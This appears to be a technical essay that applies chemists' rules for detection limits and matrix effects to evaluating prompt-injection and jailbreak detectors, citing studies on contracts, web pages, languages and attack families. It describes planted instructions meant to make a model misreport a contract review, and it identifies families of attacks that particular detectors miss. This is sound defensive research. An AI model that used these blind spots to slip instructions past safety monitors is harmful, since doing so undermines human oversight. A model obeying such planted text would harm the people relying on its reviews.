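The committee describes a laboratory that finds a banned substance and asks a second laboratory, with older equipment, to confirm it. The second laboratory reports "not detected", so the authorities cannot act, even though the two measurements may be compatible. Similarly, if one detector flags a document and another returns "safe", the operator can't tell whether the second detector's score was just below the threshold or close to zero.

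The committee also advises laboratories to record every result as measured, even a negative concentration, because deleting or rounding up low values biases later averages. The contract determines what the customer receives, but the laboratory should explain how it edited the results and keep the originals. *The edge of reason* gives the same advice about the quantitation limit, which it describes as useful for choosing a method but inappropriate as a cut-off for reporting.

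Under European guidance on pesticide residues, laboratories should report anything below the reporting limit as "less than" that limit. In a position paper, the German Chemical Society (GDCh, 2022) warns that this can mislead readers, because the same entry covers both residues that the laboratory reliably detected and samples in which it detected none. The society recommends adding a note to show which applies.

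For detectors, the advice supports storing every raw score and sharing the scores with customers, who can then reset thresholds and look for drift. The case for averaging scores is weaker. Random errors in a laboratory's low results tend to cancel out over many samples, but a thousand missed attacks that each score 0.001 still average 0.001. Attackers can use scores to refine their attacks, so a developer may prefer to log them for the customer and withhold them from whoever submitted the text.

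A raw score also needs the equivalent of a statement of uncertainty, or customers will read 0.002 as a 0.2% chance of an attack. The developer could supply the detector's version and threshold, the share of harmless texts that score at least as high as the reported score, and the miss rate for each kind of attack tested. If the developer has checked calibration, the customer also needs to know the range of scores over which calibration held and what share of the test data was attacks.

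## Testing in the kind of text the detector will face

A detector's measured error rates hold only for the kind of text used to measure them. Chemists face the same problem, because the same amount of a substance can produce different readings in clean solvent, milk and blood. They call this a matrix effect, and the matrix is everything in the sample except the substance they are looking for. For a text detector, the matrix is the text surrounding the content it is meant to detect.

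### Signal suppression in milk and beef

A mass spectrometer can detect only electrically charged molecules, so it first has to charge the molecules it measures. Other substances that arrive from the sample at the same time can interfere with the charging and weaken the signal, an effect analysts call ion suppression.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an LC-MS/MS Method for the Quantification of Methenamine*, measured this effect for a drug that Korea prohibits in dairy cattle. They added known amounts of the drug to clean solvent and to extracts of milk and beef, then compared how steeply the signal rose as the amount increased. Compared with solvent, the rise was 84.7% less steep in milk and 97.9% less steep in beef. If an analyst had calibrated the instrument in solvent, beef containing the legal limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram would have appeared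 to contain about 0.2. The researchers avoided this error by calibrating in extracts of the same food.

The standard test needs three signals, as Cortese, Gigliobianco and colleagues (2020) explain in *Compensate for or Minimize Matrix Effects?*:

- A, from a known amount of the substance in clean solvent
- B, from the same amount added to an extract of the real material
- C, from the same amount added to the real material before extraction

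The analyst then calculates

matrix effect = 100 × B / A

recovery = 100 × C / B

overall efficiency = 100 × C / A

*Validation of pharmacokinetic model for quizartinib quantified by UPLC-MS/MS* gives an example for a leukaemia drug in blood plasma. B was 70% of A and C was about 50% of B, so only about 35% of the signal remained after the whole process. The suppression was similar in plasma from three donors. A reference compound added to every sample lost the same proportion of its signal, so the laboratory could correct the result.

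Correction is harder when the effect varies. *Quantitative estimation of matrix effect, recovery and process efficiency*, part of a University of Tartu course, warns that suppression can differ between varieties of the same fruit and from day to day. It recommends testing several matrices.

### Four scores for each payload

For text, a tester can adapt the procedure by scoring four samples:

1. the payload alone
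2. the untouched host text
3. the host text with the payload inserted
4. the host text with a harmless insert of equal length in the same place

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Payload alone against the threshold | Whether the detector flags this wording at all |
| Untouched host against the threshold | False alarms caused by this kind of text |
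| Host with payload against payload alone | The matrix effect |
| Host with payload against untouched host | The response to the insertion, whatever its cause |
| Host with harmless insert against untouched host | The response to any edit |
| Host with payload against host with harmless insert | The response to the attack itself |

Suppose a detector flags 90% of payloads alone, 5% of untouched hosts, 35% of hosts with a harmless insert and 45% of hosts with a payload. Most of the flags on hosts with a payload are responses to the edit, and the attack itself accounts for only 10 percentage points. A developer who left out the harmless inserts would not see this and might report that the detector catches 45% of embedded attacks.

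The payload alone is a weaker reference than a drug in solvent, because an instruction's meaning can change with its surroundings, while a molecule is the same substance in solvent and in milk. "Answer in French" is an ordinary request when a user types it but may be an injection when it appears in a supplier's document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas first scored injected instructions without any document, then discarded the results because they did not measure the detection of embedded attacks. A score for the payload alone therefore helps explain a miss, but it should not be reported as a detection rate for injections.

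### Eleven detectors on legal contracts

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) applies all four parts of this test to legal contracts. Companies increasingly use language models to review contracts, and the other party could plant an instruction that changes the review. Contracts are also full of legitimate commands about what someone shall or shall not do, which makes a planted instruction difficult to detect.

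The researchers tested eleven freely downloadable detectors on 683 commercial contracts from a contract-review service and 510 public ones from the CUAD collection. They split each contract into segments, with a median of 13 per contract, and counted a contract as flagged if any segment scored above the default threshold of 0.5.

They then inserted 14 passages, one at a time, into 60 host contracts from each collection. Nine were meant to direct the review, for example by making the model report that a contract contained no service commitments. Three only claimed that the matter was already settled, which these detectors are not built to find. The remaining two were harmless: an ordinary clause about sending notices, and a request that any AI system include the contract's date in its summaries.

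The table lists results for the company's contracts first, then CUAD. The last two columns show how often a contract scored higher with the insert than without it, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Clean contracts flagged | Attack against untouched host | Harmless insert against untouched host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0% / 0% | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% / 2.4% | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
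| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.0% / 0.2% | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% / 4.1% | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% / 12.0% | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.55 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% / 11.8% | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% / 6.1% | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% / 42.5% | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% / 78.0% | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.57 |
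| deepset | 91.4% / 100% | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% / 100% | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.46 |

False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and neither extreme was useful. The deepset and DistilBERT detectors flagged almost any piece of contract text longer than about 20 tokens. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model raised no false alarms, but its scores barely changed when the text contained an attack.

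Horizon Labs trained its detector on attacks embedded in documents, and it has the best results in the attack column. But harmless inserts raised its scores almost as reliably as attacks did, at 0.83 against 0.90 on the company's contracts. A tester who hadn't included harmless inserts would have attributed the whole response to the attacks.

Heimann and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in each detector's scores came from the contract and how much from the insert. In one of the two collections, the contract explained 95.5% of the variation for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model and 91.0% for deepset. The insert explained less than 1% for either, no more than chance would produce. It barely affected either detector's scores, even though one detector flags no contracts and the other flags nearly all of them. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the insert explained 85.5% of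 the variation.

### Payloads that disappear in a contract

Testing payloads both alone and inside contracts separates two causes of a miss. The detector may not respond to the payload's wording at all, or it may detect the payload alone but miss it when contract text surrounds it.

Four of the nine attacks used conventional injection wording. The next table covers the seven detectors that left most of the 60 host contracts unflagged. Its third column counts only payloads that the detector flagged when tested on their own, and the last two columns count only host contracts that it left unflagged before an attack was added. Without the second restriction, a detector that flags most contracts anyway would get credit for finding attacks in them.

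| Detector | Payloads flagged alone, of 4 | The same payloads flagged in contracts | Harmless inserts flagged in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 4 | 99% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 2 | 90% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 | 67% | 2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 | 67% | 3% |
| PIGuard | 4 | 54% | 3% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 | 2% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0 | Not applicable | 0% |

ProtectAI v1 shows the largest matrix effect. It flagged three of the four payloads when they were presented alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them. A developer who tested only bare payloads would have reported a detection rate of 75%.

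The other five attacks used legal language, and none of these seven detectors flagged more than two of them, even without the host text. The main problem was the wording rather than the host text, so scanning smaller segments would probably not help much.

The false alarms in the first table depend on the default thresholds. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector caught only 38.0% of attacks in the company's contracts and 31.5% in CUAD. Five simple text-matching rules, written before the researchers scored any contracts, caught 22.2% of attacks and flagged at most 0.3% of clean contracts.

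The researchers invented the attacks because few cases of injection in real contracts have been documented. All the contracts were in English. When the researchers changed the subject of the attacks from service commitments to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2 rose from 0.37 to 0.77 in the attack comparison, and deepset fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A test with one subject therefore cannot rank detectors reliably, even for a single kind of document.

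### Language models given the same contracts

Heimann and colleagues also prompted two general-purpose language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, to look for text planted to manipulate an automated reader. In the attack comparison, Haiku scored 0.98 on the company's contracts and 0.97 on CUAD, and Opus scored 1.00 on both. The eleven detectors missed almost all of the claims that a matter was already settled, but both models detected some of them.

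Haiku flagged the harmless request to include the contract's date about 80% of the time, while Opus let it through. The researchers then had Haiku screen every contract and Opus check only those Haiku flagged. This combination caught 90.0% of the attacks that tried to direct the review, flagged none of the harmless requests, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus alone.

The language models had one advantage over the eleven detectors. Their prompt explained what counts as manipulation, whereas each detector came with its maker's own definition. The language models' false-positive rates are also less certain than they look. The study reports 1.67% and 5.00% for Haiku and zero for Opus. No whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 gives Haiku's percentages, but one and three out of 60 do, so the rates probably come from the 60 host contracts. Zero false alarms in 60 contracts is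 compatible with a true rate of up to 4.9%.

### Coherent text and meaningless padding

The contract study does not show whether the detectors missed payloads because of the length of the surrounding text (the dilution effect described earlier) or because of its content. Biswas separated the two causes by keeping the length fixed and changing the content.

The experiment used mildly worded instructions that change a model's output without asking for anything harmful. Biswas surrounded them with either a coherent, harmless document or neutral padding, and increased the length of the surrounding text from zero, where the two versions were identical, to 600 characters. In a related test, ProtectAI-v2 gave such instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone.

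At 600 characters, the instruction became almost undetectable in the coherent document, with an average score of 0.007, and slightly more suspicious in the padding, with an average of 0.600. Length alone can't explain the difference, because both texts were the same length and the instruction made up the same share of each.

A tester who pads payloads with meaningless text to simulate long documents could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. The detection limit would look better than it is, as it would for a chemist who tested only in solvent. Host texts should be real documents, or at least coherent ones.

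The effect also depends on the detector. Prompt Guard 2 scored mildly worded instructions near zero in both kinds of filler, so it had almost no signal to lose. A matrix effect close to zero can therefore mean either that a detector is robust or that it doesn't respond to the payload at all, and only the score for the payload alone shows which.

### A separate threshold for each kind of text

Park and colleagues could correct for a 97.9% loss of signal because the remaining 2.1% still rose in proportion to the amount of the drug. The closest equivalent for a detector is to set its threshold using harmless text of the kind it will face. This works only if attacks still score higher than harmless documents.

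Biswas tested detectors on emails and tables. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 98.3% of planted scams and misinformation and 99.3% of instructions that changed the output. Some harmless documents scored so high that the threshold had to rise almost to 1. Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 68.3% of the scams and misinformation when its threshold was reset in the same way. With a threshold set on direct prompts, it had missed 21.7% but flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. For both detectors, much of the apparent detection had come from a threshold that was too low for documents.

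### The same page in different formats

A software agent may read a web page as HTML, simplified text or a screenshot. Converting the page is similar to extraction in a laboratory, and Currie's rule that a detection limit covers the whole measurement process applies to it too.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared formats using 38,675 pairs of web pages, most built around injections found on real websites. The pages in each pair differed only in the injection, and the researchers checked that it survived every conversion. On the test pages, the language model GPT-OSS 20B wrongly flagged 30.3% of clean pages when they were presented as HTML, 14.8% as Markdown (lightly formatted plain text) and 35.0% as an accessibility tree, the outline that screen readers use. It detected 73.7% of the attacks in its best format and 87.7% in at least one of the three.

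A small detector that the researchers trained on such pairs flagged 1.4% of clean pages when they were in HTML and 7.4% when they were in Markdown. A developer who published only the HTML figure would mislead a customer whose agent reads Markdown.

The pairs include no harmless inserts, so they cannot show how much a detector is responding to the edit itself. This matters especially for the small detector, because it was trained to score the edited page above the original.

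*BrowseSafe++* also shows why a good result on contracts may not hold for other text. GPT-6 Astra, the prompted language model with the best overall balance of detection and precision, wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of clean web pages, depending on the format.

### Language as part of the matrix

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards, which are models that decide whether a software agent's next action is safe. They took 1,220 labelled actions and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. As controls, they reworded the request in English or changed only its spacing, which served the same purpose as a harmless insert.

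ShieldAgent, a guard built for this task, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing changed. The type of error varied between guards. With requests in Amharic, the share of attacks that Nemotron Nano 9B caught fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the share of safe actions that Nemotron 3.5 30B wrongly blocked rose by 5.0 points. Rewording the request in English had a smaller effect than translating it.

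The strongest models barely changed. But Gemini 3.8 Flash also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its stability shows only that its verdicts on this test did not depend on the request.

These averages don't show how large the effect was on some individual requests. On one question about hotels in Paris, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's actions when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. The 1,220 actions came from only 58 requests, so a few such cases can shift the averages. Nobody on the team read Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those versions with other models and back-translation.

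Larger gaps appear when the text to be judged is itself in another language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested detectors on implied hate speech. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts passed, where 0.5 is chance. PolyGuard, a detector built for many languages, scored 0.87 in English and 0.54 in its weakest language. Individual native speakers scored from 0.70 to 0.99 on the same material, with the highest score in English, so part of PolyGuard's gap may come from harder cases or less consistent labels in the other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, also found that every family of models it compared scored highest in English.

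*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 language model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study tested whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from detection. Severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme results, so native speakers should check translated test sets.

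*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a widely used test set that covers 17 languages by translating English safety data. Such a set shows whether a detector can cope with a language, but it may leave out slurs, scams and topics that originate in that language, so a developer should add texts written by native speakers. Mixed-language samples matter too, since in 24.4% of the pairs in *BrowseSafe++* the injection and the page had no language in common. Most often, these pairs had an English injection on a page in another language.

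### How many kinds of text to cover

There is no established rule for how many kinds of text a detector's developer should test. The closest model is the M10 guideline from ICH, the body that harmonises technical rules for medicines. Under M10, laboratories should test for matrix effects in material from at least six sources, such as plasma from six donors, with three repeats at both a low and a high concentration. Results from each source must be accurate to within 15%, so good results from five donors cannot make up for a failure with the sixth. Laboratories should also test samples from special groups, such as patients with impaired livers, when these are available.

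The six donors all supply the same kind of material. For a contract-review product, the equivalent would be contracts from six sources, such as different companies or law firms. Emails would need a separate test. For a general-purpose detector, six kinds of text with at least six sources for each is a reasonable minimum, although the number six is borrowed from chemistry and isn't based on measurements of text.

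A developer can choose the kinds in this order:

1. Start with the kinds that make up most of the traffic, in the formats and languages in which the detector will receive them.
2. Add rarer kinds for which a miss would be costly, such as documents that an agent reads before making a payment.
3. Add harmless text that resembles an attack, such as contracts, software instructions and security advice.
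4. Add at least one language with little training data if the product accepts it.

The developer should choose the kinds of text to test before seeing any results, so that nobody can drop a kind on which the detector does badly. Some likely problems turn out to matter little. Heimann and colleagues found that scanning errors such as "Govern ment" explained only about 3% of the variation in scores, although they had suspected these errors of causing false alarms and found them in at least 90% of the contracts they sampled.

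Sixty host texts of each kind, ten from each source, would be just enough to show at least 95% detection if the detector missed none. The developer would score five versions of each host: the untouched text, the text with the payload at a low share and at a high share, and the text with a harmless insert matched to each payload length. That makes 300 texts for each kind, or 1,800 for six kinds, for every payload tested.

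Testing with ten host documents per source can reveal only large differences between sources. If the detector flags none of ten clean contracts from one law firm, its true false-positive rate on that firm's contracts could still be as high as 26%. Measuring the false-positive rate for each kind of text requires the much larger sets of harmless text used to choose a threshold.

Developers should report the results for each kind of text separately, starting with the worst. An average over six kinds depends on how many samples of each the developer happened to collect, and a customer who screens only contracts needs the figure for contracts.

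## Counting misses by type of attack

A detection rate averaged over types of attack, like one averaged over types of text, can be high even if the detector almost never catches one of the types. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-known jailbreak styles dominate informal test collections, while less visible ones are scarce. A detector can therefore score well on these collections mainly by catching familiar attacks.

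A developer can avoid this by counting misses separately for each attack family, a group of attacks built in the same way.

### How an average hides a blind spot

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well detectors caught twelve families of published jailbreaks. Some families add text, found by automated search, that helps a harmful request get past a model's safeguards. Others translate the request into a language with little training data, split it into parts, or rewrite it to be more persuasive. They tested four detectors, each of which reads a language model's internal signals, on four models, making 16 detector-model pairs. They set the detection thresholds using real users' prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate.

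On Llama-3, the MTK detector caught an average of 74.2% of attacks across the twelve families. In one family that adds text to the request, it caught one prompt out of 500, or 0.2%. Without that family, the average would have been 80.9%, so a developer who happened to leave it out would have published a higher figure for the same detector.

The family's AUROC of 0.918 does not show the problem. If every attack in a family scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks.

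In 11 of the 16 pairs, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had a gap like this, with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. Without the family described above, 9 pairs still had such a gap, and translated requests accounted for 8 of them.

AUROC was also a poor guide to average detection at a 1% false-positive rate. A simple probe on Llama-3 had the highest average detection rate of any model-internal detector, 41.6%, with an average AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but detected only 17.4% of attacks.

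A low detection rate can have different causes. On Llama-3, a version of the detector HiddenDetect that the researchers had adapted for the test had an AUROC of 0.090 on the family with added text. Nearly all the attacks scored below nearly all the harmless prompts, so no reasonable threshold would help. MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of the same family at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, but 100% at 7.6%. The missed attacks scored just below the threshold, so a slightly different sample of harmless prompts could have changed the result a great deal. When attacks score this close to the threshold, a developer should report detection at several false-positive rates.

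### Closing one gap can open others

An obvious remedy is to add examples of the missed attacks to the bank that MTK compares each prompt with. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the bank's 800 malicious examples with prompts that were built like the missed family but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold after each change.

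The table shows detection rates at the 5% setting. Each figure is an average over three banks, so the starting values differ from those above.

| Language model | Missed family: original bank | Ordinary replacements | Lookalike replacements | Other eleven families: original bank | Ordinary replacements | Lookalike replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
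| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the lookalike examples raised detection of the missed family to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell by 5.8 and 7.1 percentage points, respectively. Ordinary replacements changed almost nothing on these two models, so the lookalikes caused both effects. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much with ordinary replacements as with lookalikes. On Mistral, the lookalikes reduced detection of the missed family as well as the others.

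The average over all twelve attack families on Llama-3 rose from 72.0% to 75.0%. If a developer published only that average, a customer who mostly faces the other eleven families would see an improvement and not learn that the detector had become worse at catching those attacks.

A detector's published configuration can also be unusually good. MTK's release fixes the random seed that selects the bank's examples for each language model. When Tehabsim and colleagues ranked 50 seeds per model by average AUROC, the released seed came first on three models and second on the fourth. On Mistral, MTK caught every prompt in the family with added text when it used the released seed, but the median detection rate over the 50 seeds was 30.3%. With every seed, MTK caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more. A developer whose detector depends on such a bank should repeat the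 family counts with several banks and publish the range.

### How many attacks a family needs

If a detector misses a share m of a family, the chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that found no misses:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 100 attacks, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. By the same formula, a developer needs 59 straight detections to support a claim of a 95% detection rate for one attack family. To be 95% confident that the claim holds for all twelve families at once, the developer needs 107 straight detections in each.

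Chemists use the same arithmetic for yes-or-no tests. The standard guide is *Assessment of performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis* (2021), published by Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories and related bodies, and CITAC, its international counterpart. The guide lists how many tests a laboratory must run to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one false result. Even a rough estimate of the rate of false results usually takes five to ten times as many tests, according to the guide, and the last column here is based on that range.

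| True rate of false results | Tests to see at least one, 95% confidence | Tests to see at least one, 99% confidence | Tests for a rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | About 300 to 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | About 1,500 to 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 | About 3,000 to 6,000 |

*Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis* (Hibbert, Teo and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop about the guide, also puts the minimum number of tests for a 1% false-positive rate at 1,500. No single laboratory can run that many for a slow or expensive method that rarely makes mistakes, so Eurachem/CITAC advise analysts to decide in advance what error rate they can accept and run enough tests to check it. If the method is cheap and widely used, analysts can refine the figure as more samples come in.

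Running 3,000 prompts through a detector costs little, so developers rarely face the chemists' problem in that form. But they lack 3,000 separate attacks of the same family. For example, one of the persuasion families in Tehabsim and colleagues' test had only 19 prompts.

MTK on Llama-3 caught 13 of those 19, or 68%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 43% to 87%. A detector with a true catch rate of 43% would have a 2.5% chance of catching 13 or more of the 19, and one with a true rate of 87% would have a 2.5% chance of catching 13 or fewer. For the family in which MTK caught one of 500, the interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%. The test on 500 prompts shows that MTK misses nearly all prompts of that kind, but 19 attacks are too few to show whether it catches most attacks of the other kind or fewer than half.

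A perfect score needs an interval too. A review of the guide for medical laboratories, *Eurachem/CITAC Guide “Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis”* (2022), gives the example of a hepatitis C test that detects all 20 infected patients. The lower limit for its detection rate is 84%, calculated by a slightly different method.

### Many versions of one request

These formulas assume that the tests are independent. Rewriting one request 500 times does not produce 500 independent tests, because whatever makes the detector miss one version will probably make it miss many of the others.

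The result of one in 500 has this weakness. All 500 prompts contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the text added to it, so they test MTK on many added texts but only one request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built the set of 850 different requests described earlier, using the same kind of added text. MTK caught 0.7% of them on Llama-3 and 99.9% on Mistral, close to the 0.2% and 100% for the single request. The broader test was needed to show that the narrow one had given roughly the right answer.

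In the broader set, MTK's detection rates were similarly low on Llama-3 (0.7%) and Vicuna (1.8%), but removing the added text had very different effects. On Llama-3, as on Llama-2, the added text had been hiding the requests, and removing it raised detection to 96.9%. On Vicuna, detection rose only to 6.7%, which means that MTK was missing the plain requests as well.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information related tests contain. If a test set of n prompts has k versions of each request, and r is the correlation between results for versions of the same request, then

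effective number of tests = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of each of 25 requests, and r is 0.8. The 500 prompts are equivalent to about 31 independent tests. If the detector misses none of them, the miss rate could be as high as 9%, whereas 500 independent tests would put it below 0.6%. The developer then can't estimate r, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the 25 requests as independent tests, which gives an upper limit of 11%.

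The 850 prompts contain different requests, but they all use the same construction and reuse added text that the original attackers had optimised for other prompts. The result therefore supports a claim about that construction, but not about every attack that adds text to a request.

### Modelling the scores

When testing alone would take too many samples, Eurachem/CITAC suggest calculating the error rate from a model of the instrument's signal. In their guide's example, a laboratory identifies the pesticide deltamethrin in olive oil by when it leaves the instrument. The laboratory accepts any signal within 0.045 minutes of the expected time, and individual times vary with a standard deviation of 0.022 minutes. Eurachem/CITAC then use the model to calculate how often the laboratory would mistake another substance for deltamethrin if that substance left the instrument 0.05 minutes earlier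 on average.

The guide's answer is 1.5%, but its formula gives the chance that the substance arrives after the pesticide's expected time. The substance's average arrival time is only 0.005 minutes outside the accepted range, so the chance that it arrives inside the range is about 41%. Without test results to check it against, a modelled error rate can be badly wrong and go unnoticed.

The same approach can greatly overestimate detection for a detector with a numerical score. Suppose that scores for attacks and harmless prompts both follow normal distributions with equal spread. An AUROC of 0.918 then puts the two averages 1.97 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 5% false-positive rate lies 1.645 standard deviations above the harmless average, so about 63% of attacks should exceed it, but MTK caught 0.2%. Tehabsim and colleagues made this comparison for several families with a high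 AUROC and low detection, and the normal model predicted much more detection than they observed.

Eurachem/CITAC warn that assuming a normal distribution can make error rates look too low, and recommend simulating the signal when its distribution has another shape. Chemists can base a simulation on repeated measurements of an instrument's behaviour. Developers have no comparable way to predict how a detector will score an unseen family of attacks. They can use a model to plan a test, but they should not present a modelled detection rate as a measured one in a disclosure.

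The guide also suggests searching reference databases, which can replace thousands of experiments. But a typical database holds one example of each material, however common that material is in practice. Public jailbreak collections are also unrepresentative, because they contain many versions of the best-known attacks.

### A common list of families

Two developers can compare their family results only if they sort attacks in the same way. The paper by Maple and colleagues proposes a classification for this purpose, published through MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. It groups attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, whatever harm the request involves, and has four main branches:

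| Branch | How the attack works |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning |
| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in an encoding, unusual characters or a structured format |
| Overt carriers | Puts the request inside role-play or an open instruction to ignore the rules |
| Composition and ordering | Splits the request into fragments or exploits the order of its parts |

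Each branch divides into narrower categories, and every prompt belongs to exactly one of the narrowest, chosen by its main method of manipulation, so a developer doesn't count the same prompt twice. MLCommons (2026) states that the release is not a benchmark, so there are no scores to compare yet. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact wording of attack templates to limit misuse, so a developer who adopts the list still needs to find or write the prompts.

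The four branches are too broad to serve as rows in a disclosure. Maple and colleagues classify added text found by automated search as perturbation. Two of the twelve attack families in Tehabsim and colleagues' test rely on such text, and MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.2% of one and 95.2% of the other. A single row for perturbation would average these two rates and hide the difference. Narrower categories avoid this, but each needs enough attacks of its own.

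The list also deliberately excludes multilingual attacks, attacks spread over several messages, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and attacks that depend mainly on social engineering. It covers only single prompts based on English requests. Translated requests would therefore have no row, even though they accounted for most of the gaps that remained in Tehabsim and colleagues' results once the worst family was set aside. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) offer a separate classification, which they have used to label 1,364 Italian conversations in which the attack emerges over several turns. For now, a developer could use the narrower MLCommons categories for single English prompts and add rows for everything else the product might face.

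### The blind-spot table

A blind-spot table lists the number of independent tests, the detection rate with its interval, and the false-positive rate for each attack family. Eurachem/CITAC recommend something similar for chemical methods, noting that a laboratory may need separate tables of correct and false results for different parts of a method's intended use.

The example below uses seven attack sets from Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK on Llama-3, with exact 95% intervals calculated from their counts. The last two rows list kinds of attack the study did not cover.

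| Attack family | Independent tests, at most | Detected | 95% interval | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text found by search | 850 | 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Persuasive rewriting, version A | 37 | 41% | 25% to 58% | 3.2% |
| Persuasive rewriting, version B | 19 | 68% | 43% to 87% | 3.2% |
| Translation into a language with little training data | 500 | 75% | 71% to 79% | 3.2% |
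| Repeated rewriting by an attacking language model | 500 | 83% | 79% to 86% | 3.2% |
| Jailbreaks found in the wild | 80 | 94% | 86% to 98% | 3.2% |
| Templates evolved by software | 500 | 96% | 93% to 97% | 3.2% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 0 | Not tested | None | None |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 0 | Not tested | None | None |

The second column includes "at most" because some prompts in a family may share a request. A developer who knows the number of separate requests should report it and use it to calculate the interval.

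The rows are sorted by the lower end of the interval, so a small family with an uncertain result appears near the top, where a customer will notice it, even if its measured detection rate looks acceptable. No family in this table supports a claim of 95% detection. The last tested family comes closest, with a measured rate of 96%, but its true rate could be 93%.

The false-positive rate is the same in every tested row because the detector used one threshold throughout. It still belongs in the table, since a product may use different thresholds for prompts and documents. The 3.2% rate comes from 500 real-user prompts and has an interval of about 2% to 5%.

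Developers should mark untested attack families as "not tested", because readers can't tell a missing row from a family that causes no trouble. A zero would be wrong, since it would mean that the developer ran the attacks and the detector caught none. Families with only a few tests should keep their numbers, because the interval already shows how uncertain those numbers are.

Customers can also use such tables to choose a second detector. The simple detector of improbable text mentioned earlier caught all 500 prompts in the family where MTK caught one. It averaged only 23.3% detection across the twelve families on Llama-3, so a customer who saw only that average would probably reject it. Running both detectors would cover that gap, with a false-positive rate of up to 8.0%, the sum of their separate rates.

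## What a detection limit can say about attackers who adapt

The most serious objection to borrowing chemists' rules is that an attacker can rewrite a prompt until it gets through, whereas a pesticide does not change to avoid the instrument. A measured probability of detection applies to a stated population of attacks, and an attacker can choose an attack outside that population. Searching for attacks against a particular detector generally lowers its detection rate.

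The objection is right that a detection limit does not mean that someone looking for misses will usually fail. An LOD95 allows a miss rate of up to 5%. Because a detector usually gives the same text the same score, an attack that gets through once will keep getting through until the developer changes something.

### What known attacks can rule out

A test on known attacks can still expose a bad detector. Anyone able to invent new attacks can also reuse old ones, so the miss rate on the weakest known family is a minimum for what a well-informed attacker can achieve. An attacker who knew that the MTK detector misses almost every prompt in one family on Llama-3 would use that family, and its average over all twelve families would be irrelevant. (The attack also has to work on the model behind the detector, which may refuse a prompt that the detector missed.)

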